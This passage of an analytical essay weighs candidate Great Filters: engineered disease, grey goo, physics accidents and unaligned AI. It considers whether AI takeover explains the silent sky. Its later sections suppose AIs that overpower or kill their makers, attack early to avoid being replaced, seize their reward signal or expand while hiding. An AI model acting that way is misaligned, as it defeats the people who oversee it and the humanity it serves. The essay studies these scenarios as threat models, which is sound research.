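A short mean lifetime does not by itself explain why nobody has expanded. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) makes optimistic assumptions about how readily life and intelligence arise, and infers from the absence of contact that technological civilisations typically last at most about 5,000 years. Otherwise, we would expect more than one to exist in the galaxy at a time. But if lifetimes followed Sotos's formula with a mean of 5,000 years, 82% of civilisations would last at least 1,000 years, and many of them might have begun to spread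 by then. Explaining the lack of expansion therefore requires a much higher risk of destruction than explaining the lack of contact.

### Defences, dispersal and variation

Sotos's most extreme results depend on the same risk continuing for many lifetimes. An effective defence reduces E because it leaves fewer people with the means to end civilisation. If E falls to zero after T years, the chance of survival stops falling at e⁻ᴱᴾᵀ. With EP at 0.01, a civilisation vulnerable for 50 years has a 61% chance of surviving, and one vulnerable for 200 years has a 14% chance. The danger has to last about 1,270 years to be a near-universal filter, or the 164 years calculated above if the number of actors keeps growing.

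Sotos doubts that defences would end the danger so soon. If a million different attacks are possible and each takes a year to counter, a civilisation could be vulnerable for a million years. A defence must also reach everyone, and leaders must decide to use it in time. These last two difficulties seem serious, but counting attacks one at a time probably exaggerates the problem, because one defence can counter many attacks. Filtering a building's air, for example, protects its occupants from new airborne diseases as well as known ones.

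Another difficulty is that Sotos counts a civilisation as ended when it can no longer communicate between stars. A disease could cause this without killing everyone, by disrupting the industries a crowded planet depends on. That makes the end easier to reach, but it also leaves survivors who could rebuild. If they did so every 10,000 years, they could make 50,000 attempts. With E fixed, the danger would then have to last about 2,350 years each time, instead of 1,270, to keep the planet's total chance of success at 3 in a million. Recovery therefore makes the filter harder to sustain, but the model still works because the chance of survival falls so steeply with time.

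Dispersal is a bigger problem. Sotos recommends treating each settled planet as a separate civilisation, since one attack need not reach them all. If each settlement fails at a rate EP and founds new ones at a higher rate b, the chance that the line of settlements lasts indefinitely is 1 − EP/b. With EP at 0.01, that chance is 50% if each settlement founds another self-sufficient one every 50 years. New settlements would also start small, so fewer people in each would have the means to destroy it.

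The model allows for colonies only if they do not multiply quickly, and Sotos thinks this limit matters little because we do not see a galaxy full of colonies. That reasoning is circular if the aim is to explain why the galaxy is empty. His better argument is that interstellar colonisation is far harder than biotechnology and will therefore come later. But settlements around the home star would already give considerable protection, and Sotos himself cites a 2013 paper by Cooper, who expects civilisations to develop biotechnology and spaceflight at about the same time. Moving from biological bodies to machines might protect a civilisation less than it seems, since Sotos expects designed software to be less diverse than living things and so easier to attack with a single piece of malware.

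The most damaging objection is that civilisations differ. Sotos remarks that spreading P around its average would only shorten lifetimes. This is right for differences among the members of one civilisation, because a single determined attacker can end it. Differences between civilisations have the opposite effect. The dangerous ones end early, the safest survive, and the average risk among those remaining keeps falling. If EP follows an exponential distribution across civilisations, with most below the average and a few far above it, the share surviving after y years is

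1/(1 + my)

where m is the average value of EP. The table compares this case with the original model and with a defence that ends the danger after 200 years. The average EP starts at 0.01 in every column.

| Years | Same constant risk everywhere | Danger ends after 200 years | Risk varies between civilisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 37% | 50% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 14% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 14% | 9% |
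| 10,000 | 4 in 10⁴⁴ | 14% | 1% |

With this much variation, about 9,900 out of a million civilisations would survive 10,000 years. For only 3 in a million to survive that long, no more than about 8 in a million could have a risk low enough to give them a mean lifetime of 10,000 years or longer.

Civilisations are unlikely to be so alike. P depends on psychology and social organisation, and a species whose members rarely harm strangers could easily be thousands of times safer than ours. Accidents reduce this difference, since even a peaceful species makes mistakes in its laboratories. Close surveillance could also make attacks much rarer, although a government able to watch everyone might itself prevent expansion. Engineered disease is therefore a serious candidate for part of the filter, but it can account for most of a large filter only if even the safest civilisations face a high risk.

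### Replicators that cannot leave their planet

Besides space probes, replicators could be microscopic machines. In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could spread like pollen and destroy the living world within days, a scenario that became known as grey goo.

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) asked how fast self-replicating nanomachines could consume life on Earth. He estimated that the smallest plausible replicator would need at least about 100 seconds to copy itself. At that speed, if nothing else slowed it down, one replicator would take about two hours to multiply into enough machines to use up the carbon in all living things.

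Several physical limits make this unrealistic. Replicators carried by the wind from a single place would need about a month to reach the whole planet, although Freitas does not think this limit is decisive. They would also run short of particular elements, such as sulphur. Existing designs need so much of it that gathering it could make copying up to 41 times slower.

Energy is a more basic limit, because ordinary rock contains very little of it. The natural radioactivity in a cubic metre of rock supplies at most a few ten-millionths of a watt, while proposed microscopic machines would need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre. Living matter contains much more energy and also supplies carbon, so plants and animals would be the main fuel.

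Freitas considers waste heat the most restrictive limit. He assumes that building a kilogram of replicators releases about 100 megajoules. If they worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, they would need around 20 months to finish. Faster replicators would produce more heat and be easier to detect, and above the boiling point of water they would start to ruin their own food supply. Much slower ones would have to outpace the regrowth of plants, which Freitas estimates would mean destroying 0.4% to 10% of living matter every year.

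Freitas concludes that people could detect the replicators early and stop them. His calculations support early detection better than they support stopping the replicators. Waste heat limits how fast replicators can spread, but not how much they can eventually consume, and 20 months is very little time to invent a defence. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* accepts that countermeasures would take significant effort to develop and deploy, and argues that attempts to block research would fail and would mainly slow down responsible groups working on defences. If that is true everywhere, a civilisation's survival could depend on building its defences before anyone builds the replicators.

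It is harder to argue that nearly every civilisation would destroy itself this way. Freitas thought it highly unlikely that such a capable machine would arise purely by accident, because designing one would take a long and deliberate effort. In 2004 Drexler himself moved away from the scenario in a paper with Chris Phoenix. Their message, as Drexler (2004) explained in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, was that machines that do not copy themselves offer a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things atom by atom. Drexler still held that physics allows runaway replicators, but a civilisation could have the benefits of the technology without building anything close to one. Some researchers doubt that this kind of manufacturing is possible at all.

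This leaves deliberate use as the main danger, and Sotos's model applies to it as it does to disease. The risk depends on how many people could build a replicator, how likely each is to release it, and how much these figures vary between civilisations. There is less reason to expect every civilisation to develop self-copying machines than biotechnology, because no medical need pushes them to do so.

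Planet-bound replicators meet the other conditions very well. A machine that consumes plants and animals stops when none are left, and nothing in its design would carry it to another planet. Replicators that can travel between stars are a different case, because we might see them spreading. Freitas also considered machines that use rock and sunlight, which could multiply until they equaled the mass of all life on Earth in about 2.6 years. They might last much longer, but they too would stay on the planet's surface.

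The heat would be brief. Even if a million civilisations in our galaxy had ended this way over the last five billion years, we would expect only about 0.0003 planets still warm from it at any moment.

The destruction would also be much harder to recover from than a war or a plague. Up to half of the mass of life on Earth may be bacteria, and some of them live kilometres underground, where replicators would find little oxygen or fuel. If only those underground bacteria survived, complex cells and sexual reproduction would have to evolve again. Hanson thinks both steps may have been very hard, so his argument that life would recover in time gives little reassurance here.

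### Accidents in physics experiments

A physics accident comes closest to the discovery that Bostrom describes. An experiment might create conditions that do not occur naturally and start a process that destroys the planet, perhaps by turning ordinary matter into a more stable form. If theory did not predict the danger, careful civilisations would run the experiment as readily as reckless ones, whatever their politics. The differences between civilisations that weaken the case for engineered disease would therefore matter little here. No one would survive to rebuild, no bacteria would be left to evolve again, and the remains might be too small and dark for us to notice.

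The experiment would have to happen before a civilisation spread to other planets, since the loss of the Earth would do no direct harm to a self-sufficient settlement on Mars. It would therefore have to be within the means of a civilisation on one planet, and attractive enough for practically every such civilisation to try. One proposed accident, vacuum decay, would spread beyond the planet, changing the state of empty space in a region growing at almost the speed of light. What we could see before it reached us is a separate question.

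There is good evidence that the experiments carried out so far are safe. Cosmic rays, some with far more energy than any accelerator has produced, have struck the Earth and the Moon for billions of years without destroying either. A dangerous experiment would have to do something that these natural collisions do not, and nobody has identified one. Physics accidents fit the conditions so well largely because we can imagine them with whatever properties a filter needs.

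The same is true of technologies that nobody has thought of. Bostrom notes that people recognised many existential risks only in recent decades, and infers that others probably remain undiscovered. That seems right, since a civilisation less than a century into the nuclear age is unlikely to have listed every dangerous discovery. But this is no reason to think that any of the missing ones is nearly always fatal. The silent sky would be a reason to think so only if the steps we have already passed were too easy to explain the silence on their own.

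## The case that unaligned AI cannot be the filter

An AI that overpowers its makers and then settles other stars, like the paperclip maker, has passed the filter. Bostrom's 2008 essay nevertheless included superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, among the candidates for a future filter. He drew his candidates from the existential risks, which include AI takeover, and an AI that overpowers its makers looks like the kind of technology he had in mind, one that nearly every civilisation discovers and hardly any survives.

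### How the argument developed

Katja Grace seems to have been the first to point this out, in a November 2010 blog post called *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*. (The light cone is the region an AI could eventually reach, and the explosion is rapid growth in its power.) She had just finished an undergraduate thesis that dealt with the Great Filter.

Hanson used Grace's point the same week on Overcoming Bias, while trying to reconcile two estimates of the danger to humanity. When he scaled up from past wars and epidemics, he got a very low chance that anything similar would kill everyone, but the size of the filter suggested that the danger could be much greater. A new kind of disaster, with no smaller precedents, would explain the difference. He expected many readers to propose unfriendly AI, which Grace had shown could not be the filter.

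For the same reason, Hanson rejected fast-spreading grey goo and the risk that our descendants' values will diverge from ours. This left him with slow grey goo, engineered pandemics, sudden extreme climate change, nuclear war, a totalitarian government that ends growth, and hostile aliens. He thought each unlikely on its own merits.

Hanson remarked in another post that the disaster ahead of us can't be an unfriendly super-AI, "because that should be visible". Lewis's *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* develops this remark into a fuller argument. If the filter is ahead of us and AI is a major part of it, then other civilisations' AIs should be spreading across the universe. Either we should see them, or they should already have reached our planet and used it for something else, in which case we wouldn't exist. But we do exist, and we don't see any such AIs.

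The people most worried about AI did not dispute this. A commenter from the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, joined the forum discussion of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, the same post under a slightly different title. He replied that, as far as he could recall, nobody at the institute had ever thought unaligned AI could be the filter. In their view, unfriendly AI made the silence harder to explain.

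Oesterheld, in *Civilizational filters and distribution of values in the multiverse*, makes the weaker claim that uncontrolled AI does not work well as an explanation for the silent sky, because it *could* colonise space as a relic of the civilisation that built it. He asks which values end up with power across many civilisations. An AI takeover matters to that question much as extinction does, since the civilisation that built the AI loses its influence either way. He therefore treats takeover separately from the filters, as an event that favours careful and well-coordinated civilisations but does not explain the empty sky.

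By 2023 the argument was familiar enough that *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* assumes it and considers AIs that travel faster than light as a possible exception.

### What the argument assumes

The argument works only if an unaligned AI outlives its makers, seeks resources beyond its own star system, and uses them in a way we could see.

The AI's survival is the easiest of these to accept. An AI that can overpower a whole civilisation can probably also run the power stations and factories it needs, although it might fail if it attacked too early.

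Two papers give reasons to expect an unaligned AI to gather resources. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system pursuing almost any goal will tend to protect itself, keep its goal unchanged and gather resources, unless its designers prevent this. It needs no instinct to do so. Matter and energy, for example, are useful whether the goal is to make paperclips or to prove theorems. Bostrom extended the idea to space in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). As technology improves, probes that copy themselves use very few resources compared with what they gather, so a superintelligence with no rivals would have a reason to keep expanding for a very wide range of goals. Even an AI with a modest goal could use more computers to check that it had achieved the goal, or more defences to protect the result.

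*Instrumental Divergence* (2024), by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, is probably the most careful criticism. Gallow considers a perfectly rational agent whose desires are picked at random, and finds that it would tend to keep its desires, leave less to chance and give itself more choices later. He finds no general tendency to gather resources. Developers don't pick goals at random, so this leaves open what real AIs would want, but it shows that a tendency to gather resources doesn't follow from rationality alone.

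The comments on *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, a short forum post from 2014, contain a more specific objection. One commenter says that a powerful AI that stays at home is implausible, because energy is useful for nearly any goal. A second replies that distant energy is nearly useless for a local goal, because space travel is so slow compared with the speed at which an AI works. At half the speed of light, a probe takes more than eight years to reach the nearest star, and anything it beams home takes at least another four. The second commenter also expects many unaligned AIs to begin as weapons or as failed attempts at a safe AI, with goals that their developers had tried to confine to one planet.

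Local goals are a serious possibility, but the argument about the silent sky doesn't need most AIs to expand. Suppose that AI ends a fraction q of the civilisations that reach our stage, and that a fraction g of those AIs go on to expand visibly. Each civilisation then has a chance

p = q × g

of producing an AI that we would notice. With a million civilisations at our stage, p is again limited to about 3 in a million. For AI to be the main filter, q must be close to one, so no more than about 3 in a million of the AIs could have expanded. If as many as one in a hundred expanded, AI could have ended at most about 3 civilisations in 10,000.

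So a critic has to show that practically no unaligned AI would expand, which is much more than Gallow's result or the comments about local goals establish. The objection is stronger if there are fewer civilisations. If AI had destroyed 1,000 civilisations, and each AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of expanding, we would still have a 37% chance of seeing nothing.

The last assumption, that we could see the expansion, holds about as well for AIs as for their makers. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, points out that a rogue singleton (a single agent in control of everything) would be as visible while colonising the universe as the aliens who built it. This is true if both use resources on the same scale. Hanson expected that some colonists would use nearly all the matter and energy within economic reach, including "backwater" systems like ours, even if the richest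 resources were elsewhere. He also expected great diversity among colonists, since nobody could keep them all alike without faster-than-light travel.

Some of that reasoning is weaker for an AI. If it copies its goal exactly into every probe, its colonies need not become diverse, and an AI that wanted to stay hidden could perhaps do so everywhere. The variety then has to come from different civilisations building different AIs. With a million such AIs, it would be surprising if every one stayed hidden. An AI that spread at almost the speed of light is another exception, since we might have very little warning before it arrived.

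### How much we learn about AI from the silence

If N other civilisations reached our stage, and each had a chance p of producing an expanding AI that we would have noticed, the chance of silence is (1 − p)ᴺ, as for any other kind of visible expansion. We know neither N nor p, but a small example shows how to reason about both at once. Suppose that N is either 0 or 1,000 and p is either 0.1 or 0.001, and that before looking at the sky we think all four combinations equally likely. Assume for now that only expanding AIs could break the silence. To update, we multiply each starting probability by the chance of silence in that case, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

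| Other civilisations (N) | Chance of an expanding AI (p) | Probability before | Chance of silence | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 25% | 100% | 42% |
| 0 | 0.001 | 25% | 100% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 25% | 2 in 10⁴⁶ | practically zero |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 25% | 37% | 16% |

We can almost certainly rule out the combination of many civilisations and a high chance of expanding AI. But the probability that p is 0.1 has fallen only from 50% to 42%, because it may be that nobody else has reached our stage. In that case the sky would be empty whatever p is, so its emptiness would not be evidence about AI.

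We learn much more about how many civilisations there are. The probability that there are 1,000 others falls from 50% to about 16%, because that many is now plausible only if expanding AIs are rare.

The size of the update depends on how likely we thought other civilisations were at the start. The results below use the same two values of p, still equally likely.

| Initial probability of 1,000 other civilisations | Probability that p is 0.1, after seeing the silence |
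|---|---|
| 10% | 49% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 99% | 3% |

Anyone who is nearly sure that the galaxy once held many civilisations like ours should therefore become nearly sure that expanding AIs are rare, but those who doubt there were that many have hardly any reason to change their minds about AI.

The example also understates the uncertainty about N. Nobody knows how often life begins, and credible estimates differ by many powers of ten. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, an overview of a paper he wrote with two colleagues, Sandberg makes the general point that the silence shifts our most uncertain estimates the most, and so favours rare life and an early filter.

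If we let N, the expected number of other civilisations, vary more widely, nearly all of the update is to N. Suppose N could be any power of ten from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁶, with all 27 equally likely. The probability that p is 0.1 then falls only from 50% to about 48%, while the probability that N is at least 1,000 falls from 15% to less than 1%.

Grace draws a stronger conclusion in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. She starts from the same observation, that if an AI from Earth is going to take over much of the reachable universe, our star will have passed the whole filter, and we would be roughly the first civilisation in our past light cone to get this far. She then argues that a large total filter is evidence for larger obstacles both before and after our stage. A future with an AI explosion requires there to be almost no later obstacles, so the evidence counts against it. This agrees with the tables,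 where the probability always falls, but it falls a long way only for people who start out confident that there are many civilisations, or who accept the self-indication assumption (the SIA of her title), which favours hypotheses with more observers in our situation.

### Lewis's trade-off

Lewis thinks that the more confident we are that the filter is ahead, the less we should expect AI to be the main existential risk, because the many civilisations caught by the filter have evidently not produced expanding AIs. Conversely, if we are confident that AI is the main risk, we should think that most of the filter is behind us, since otherwise we would see the AIs.

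The four cases support this. Before we look at the sky, N and p are independent. The silence makes them dependent without revealing either. Someone who then learns that there were 1,000 other civilisations can conclude that p is 0.001, and someone who learns that p is 0.1 can conclude that there were no other civilisations.

The trade-off applies even if only a small part of the filter is ahead. Hanson's filter is 20 powers of ten, spread over 10²⁰ stars. If a tenth of it is ahead, the first 18 powers have left about 100 civilisations at our stage, and each can have had at most about a 3% chance of producing an expanding AI. If a twentieth is ahead, there are about ten civilisations and the limit rises to 26%. So people who believe in a substantial future filter cannot also think that expanding AIs are common, although the limit is looser if the filter is mostly behind us.

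Lewis goes further and says the silence is substantial evidence for attributing a smaller proportion of existential risk to AI. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely someone initially thinks it is that there are 1,000 civilisations. "Substantial" is fair if they say 90%, because the probability of the higher AI risk then falls from 50% to 19%, but it falls by only one percentage point if they say 10%.

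Lewis's conclusion is also limited to AIs that expand. An AI that killed its makers but did not expand would contribute to q without contributing to p, so the silence would not directly limit how likely such an AI is. His trade-off therefore covers the total risk from AI only if a good share of dangerous AIs would expand.

### Armstrong's dilemma

In *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, Stuart Armstrong argues that once a civilisation has AI, the AI could easily colonise the universe, so the filter must strike before AI becomes possible. If AI is easy to build, we could conceivably have built it already or be about to. That leaves no room for the filter between our stage and AI, so it must be behind us.

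Armstrong does not distinguish between AIs that obey their makers and AIs that don't, because either could expand. His argument therefore implies that any other future filter, such as a disease, a war or a physics accident, can explain the silence only if it strikes before someone builds an AI that can leave the planet.

This limit is very strict if AI comes soon after our stage. Suppose other disasters strike at a constant rate and have to reduce a civilisation's chance of reaching AI to 3 in a million.

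| Time from our stage to AI | Risk needed each year |
|---|---|
| 50 years | 22% |
| 100 years | 12% |
| 1,000 years | 1.3% |

The 1% annual risk in Sotos's example might be nearly enough to explain a silent sky if it lasted a thousand years, but most civilisations would survive fifty years of it.

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests a way to escape the dilemma: AI is fairly easy, but something nearly always destroys a civilisation just before it gets there. Another replies that civilisations would probably make their discoveries in different orders. If even a small share of them reached AI first, that would be enough to fill the sky, so the fatal discovery would have to come before AI on practically every planet. That seems possible only if it were a necessary step towards AI, or if the early stages of AI were themselves the danger, for example in weapons.

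Another commenter makes a better objection, that the claim that colonisation is easy needs far more support here than in an ordinary forecast. The silence means that something surprising happens somewhere on the path from dead matter to the stars, so we have to consider explanations that would normally be too unlikely to mention, such as a mistake in our astrophysics. Suppose someone is certain that 1,000 civilisations reached our stage and that each had a one in ten chance of producing an AI that would expand if it could, but allows a 1% chance that travel between stars is impossible. If travel is possible, the chance of silence is about 2 in 10⁴⁶, so after seeing the silence they should be practically certain that travel is impossible. A 1% doubt is therefore enough to overturn the engineering case for anyone who doesn't also doubt that the other civilisations exist.

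*The Great Filter isn't magic either*, a 2017 follow-up, argues similarly that if our models predict a galaxy full of visible life, at least one of them must be wrong, however reliable they all look. It adds that people who fear a late filter should increase that fear even when everything seems to be going well, because other civilisations presumably also thought things were going well before they failed. This is sound advice for someone who already believes in a late filter, but it gives them no particular reason to fear an AI that would spread visibly across the galaxy.

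So Armstrong's dilemma has more than two options. The filter may be early, AI may be hard to build, or expansion may be much harder or less visible than it looks. An early filter seems the most natural explanation, because we are so uncertain about the origin of life that an empty sky doesn't require any other.

### Why the argument doesn't make AI safe

Some people take the silence as a reason to worry less about AI. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues that unless we are unique, something must limit the growth of civilisations not far beyond our own level. That limit might be self-destruction, but it could not be an AI that consumes resources without end. The post concludes that we have good reason to worry about the Great Filter but little reason to worry about the usual AI scenario.

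The conclusion depends on the words "unless we are unique", which amount to deleting both rows in which N is 0 from the four cases. That leaves only the row with 1,000 civilisations and rare expanding AIs, where AI does look safe. The post relies on the idea that we should not assume our planet is special. But our existence is almost no evidence of how many planets produce observers, and the silence is evidence that the number is small.

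The commenter from the Singularity Institute also hoped that some hidden factor makes civilisations rare. He warned against assuming that people who fear AI must have relied on the filter. They had other reasons, namely what an AI could do and how hard it is to give it the right goals. Showing that AI does not explain the silence removes one possible argument for the danger but does not affect those reasons.

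We also cannot infer from the silence whether an expanding AI would be friendly. A civilisation that keeps control of its AI may well settle the stars, and we would see that too. Suppose that in each of the four cases a civilisation has a further 1% chance of expanding visibly while keeping control of its AI. If there are 1,000 civilisations and p is 0.001, the chance of an empty sky falls from 37% to about 16 in a million. This practically rules out both cases with many civilisations and leaves the two cases with none equally probable, so the probability that p is 0.1 returns to almost exactly its initial 50%.

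The modest update against AI in the original example depended on assuming that no other outcome would be visible to us. If civilisations that avoid a takeover also tend to expand, then an empty sky is evidence against good outcomes as well as bad ones. Grace accepts this, and says we are less likely to colonise space peacefully and also less likely to do it "horribly". The balance between those two outcomes depends on how hard it is to align an AI, which astronomers have no data on.

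Lewis uses an example to show that unaligned AI could still be a danger to us even if it isn't the filter. In the example, a planet has one chance in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) of producing intelligent life, and intelligent life has one chance in ten of developing superintelligence safely. With 10²⁴ planets in view, the expected number of other civilisations would be about 10⁻⁷⁶. The rarity of intelligent life would explain the empty sky, but we would still have a 90% chance of losing control of our own AI.

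## The case that AI could still be the filter

An AI that kills its makers can explain the silent sky if it then breaks down, stays at home or spreads without our noticing. Several researchers have proposed AI as the filter, though they write much more about how it could end a civilisation than about what it would do afterwards.

### Bailey's elimination and Garrett's deadline

Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, arrives at AI as a candidate by ruling out the alternatives. He considers natural disasters too rare, citing a 2019 study that puts their chance of ending humanity at less than 1 in 14,000 a year, and probably less than 1 in 87,000. Climate change is slow enough for people to respond, and nuclear weapons are hard to build and have not destroyed us so far. Bailey thinks a filter must strike too quickly for anyone to adapt, so he looks to technologies that spread easily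 and that nobody fully understands. He compares advanced AI to a second intelligent species, and notes that the Neanderthals died out after modern humans arrived.

Bailey eliminates the strongest alternative, a rare origin of life, because it would make the Earth special, but our own existence cannot show that life is common. His conclusion also fits a silent sky badly, because the AI he imagines has already spread between the stars. It is the offspring of some other species, "moving through the cosmos" and destroying any biological rivals that reveal themselves. He adds that finding an alien AI with no sign of its makers would support his view. Such a discovery would suggest that AIs can replace their makers, but also that they can survive without them, which a filter has to prevent.

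Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, expects superintelligence perhaps within a few decades, but thinks a self-sustaining settlement on another planet could take many decades or even centuries. AI is mainly a computing problem, and progress speeds up as data and processing power grow, while space travel is constrained by limited energy, the strength of materials and a hostile environment. If the order is the same everywhere, every civilisation develops superintelligence while it still lives on one planet. Garrett infers that civilisations able to communicate by radio last about 100 to 200 years.

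He puts this lifetime into the Drake equation, a standard way of estimating how many such civilisations exist in the galaxy at one time:

N = R\* · f_p · n_e · f_l · f_i · f_t · L

R\* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the average number of suitable planets around each of those stars. The next three terms are the fractions of planets on which life, then intelligence, then advanced technology appears. L is the lifetime of a civilisation in years. Garrett puts the product of the first three terms at 0.1 a year and gives the next three an optimistic combined value of 0.1. The number of civilisations, N, is therefore about 0.01 × L, which comes to one or two if L is 100 to 200 years.

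The lifetime is an assumption about when the disaster strikes. A short lifetime can explain why radio telescopes detect nothing, but not why no civilisation has expanded. Garrett's optimistic values imply a new civilisation every hundred years, or 50 million over five billion years. For even a 5% chance of an empty sky, the expected number of visible expansions from all 50 million can be no more than three. If each civilisation faced a constant risk of destruction and the average lifetime were 200 years, about 340,000 of them would last a thousand years.

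Garrett reports that biologists suggest values many powers of ten smaller for the life and intelligence terms. With those values, the galaxy would probably be empty even if AI were not a filter. He also accepts that a machine civilisation would be especially well adapted to space travel, so his explanation requires the AIs to fail as well as kill their makers.

In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Wim Naudé briefly suggests that superintelligence may be a technology that every civilisation discovers and none survives. Most of the paper argues that alien AIs probably exist and threaten us, which would require many of them to have outlived their makers.

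### War before the machines can look after themselves

A war could destroy AI systems along with their makers. Garrett expects rival groups to turn AI into a weapon before it becomes superintelligent. Automated systems react faster than people, so they could escalate a conflict far beyond what either side intended, perhaps into a nuclear war. AI systems that still relied on human-run power stations and chip factories would then lose most of their electricity and supply of new chips.

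This meets two of the four conditions well, because the war comes before dispersal and leaves no machine that could expand. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* places the period of danger before a civilisation has off-planet industry that AI can run, repair and extend with little help, and guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from that point. For only 3 civilisations in a million to survive, a constant risk would have to be about 22% a year over 50 years, or 6% a year over 200. AI could also shorten this period, since Garrett expects it to be a key tool for settling other planets.

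To be the filter, a nuclear war that AI helped cause would have to happen to nearly every civilization and end each one permanently. Those conditions are as hard to meet as they are for any nuclear war. AI could make such a war more likely without making it any more thorough.

Engineered disease fits better, because AI might increase the number of people able to cause it. In Sotos's example, the chance of survival falls to 3 in a million after about 1,270 years. If AI gave ten times as many people the means to end civilisation, the same fall would take about 127 years, which is within Garrett's range. But AI could also help people design vaccines and detect outbreaks, and civilisations would still differ in how careful they were.

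In these cases AI is a contributor, but the filter is the war or the disease. Removing AI would leave much of the danger in place, and a civilisation that prevented war or disease by other means would still have to deal with AI.

### An AI that cannot live without its makers

An AI might deliberately kill everyone and then be unable to maintain itself. Garrett's example of such an attack is a highly infectious, fatal virus. The virus would leave the power stations and factories standing, but the AI would have to run them, and its chips would eventually wear out. Making new ones depends on mines, chemical works, precision tools and the people who repair them.

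A simple model shows what failure requires. Suppose that each generation of machinery can produce a fraction r of the machinery needed to replace it. After k generations, the AI's industrial capacity is

rᵏ

times what it was at the start. If r is 0.9 and machines last ten years, capacity falls to 1% after about 440 years. If r is 0.5, it takes about 66 years. If r rises above 1, the industry grows instead.

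The AI therefore has decades or centuries to raise r above 1. It would start with its makers' libraries, spare parts and surviving robots, and no one would compete for them. An AI intelligent enough to defeat a civilisation seems likely to succeed. It could still fail if its abilities were very uneven, so that it was excellent at designing viruses but poor at running mines, or if it lost most of its computers before it had built enough robots.

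A capable AI would also have a reason to delay an attack until it could survive without its makers. It might attack earlier if they were about to replace it, because even a one in ten chance of surviving would be better than none. But at those odds, a tenth of the AIs that attacked early would survive, and many of them could expand into space. For the sky to stay empty, early attacks would have to be common and almost always destroy the AI too.

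If this happened everywhere, AI itself would be the filter. The failure would come before a civilization spread through space, and it would leave no expanding machine behind. It would also be fairly permanent, since any species that evolved later could make the same mistake.

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, describes a version of the AI filter that involves no attack. Contraception lets an intelligent species control its reproduction, its population shrinks, and machines take over more of the work. When its last members die, the machines stop, because they were only tools. Dougan infers from the silent sky that machines do not become conscious, since otherwise we would see them colonising the universe.

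The filter here is depopulation rather than AI. It would have to reach every group within every civilisation, because any group that kept having enough children would eventually make up most of the population. The point about consciousness is also doubtful, because a tool that can mine, repair itself and launch copies could spread through space without being conscious if someone had given it a task that required it to spread.

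### Goals that run out

An AI could also kill its makers, achieve its goals and expand no further. In 2024 the astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio argued in Scientific American that machines would far surpass biological brains, which may be near their limits. They thought natural selection would no longer apply, so posthuman evolution "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all". *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* disputes this assumption. Selection could also return if AIs made imperfect copies of themselves, because those that copied themselves most would come to outnumber the rest.

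A similar disagreement arose in 2026. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, which appeared in June, the astrophysicist Sergey Popov had argued in May that civilisations would hand their largest decisions to AI. A rational AI would then reject expansion across the galaxy if prestige or romance were the main motive. The June paper agrees about prestige, but replies that an AI could still want backups in case a disaster destroyed everything in one place. It states the condition for sending them as

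pV > c

where p is the chance of such a disaster in a billion years, V the value of what the backups would save, and c their cost in the same units.

Sending a probe could take very little energy. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of light speed has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, and humanity uses roughly 13 million times as much energy in a year. Suppose an AI with humanity's energy supply valued its survival at only one year of that supply. Counting only kinetic energy, it would gain from sending a probe that reduced its risk of destruction by more than about 1 in 13 million. Designing a probe that could maintain itself for thousands of years would take far more resources, but the AI would have billions of years to do it.

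This reply fails if the AI doesn't value its own survival. Someone might build an AI to win a war and then switch itself off, and it might kill everyone while fighting. Such an AI would meet the conditions on timing and traces very well. An AI that seized control of its own reward signal might also stop pursuing anything beyond its planet, though it would still have a reason to protect the signal. Its star could supply energy for billions of years, so it wouldn't need to leave soon.

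An AI might also stay home out of caution, for fear that distant copies would change and come back as rivals. Carl Sagan and William Newman warned in 1983 that probes that copied themselves without limit could endanger the whole galaxy. An AI could still send probes that copied themselves only within strict limits or not at all, and a few small backups might be too faint for us to notice.

AI would be the filter if AIs usually took over from their makers and then never left their home planet. An AI that later switched itself off would leave the planet free for another species to evolve, while one that stayed in control could block new attempts for as long as it lasted. The main weakness of this argument is that an AI's goals depend on who builds it and why, so it is hard to believe that nearly all AIs would stay at home.

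### Rivals on one planet and between stars

Several AIs could emerge on the same planet and destroy one another. This would explain the silence only if their war left no winner able to rebuild, since a winner would have the planet's resources and no rival to stop it. If even one such war in a thousand left a winner, Garrett's 50 million civilisations would produce up to 50,000 winners. AIs would also have good reason to avoid a war that none could survive. If they did fight, they could store copies of themselves in protected places.

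If every copy of the AIs and every factory were lost, the outcome would be early, permanent and hard to see. AI itself would be the filter, because the danger would come from AIs that had already escaped control rather than from an AI-accelerated war between states.

A conflict between AIs from different stars raises other problems. Naudé discusses the dark forest, an idea named after a novel by Cixin Liu, in which civilisations hide because others may destroy them. It assumes that nobody can be sure of anyone else's intentions over interstellar distances, and that a weak civilisation might quickly become a strong one.

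Naudé sets out the argument as a game. Earth decides whether to broadcast, and an alien civilisation that hears the broadcast can reply, stay silent or strike. A strike gives Earth a payoff of −1 and the attacker a positive payoff for removing a possible threat. Every other outcome gives both sides zero. A civilisation that hears Earth will therefore strike, so Earth does best to stay silent.

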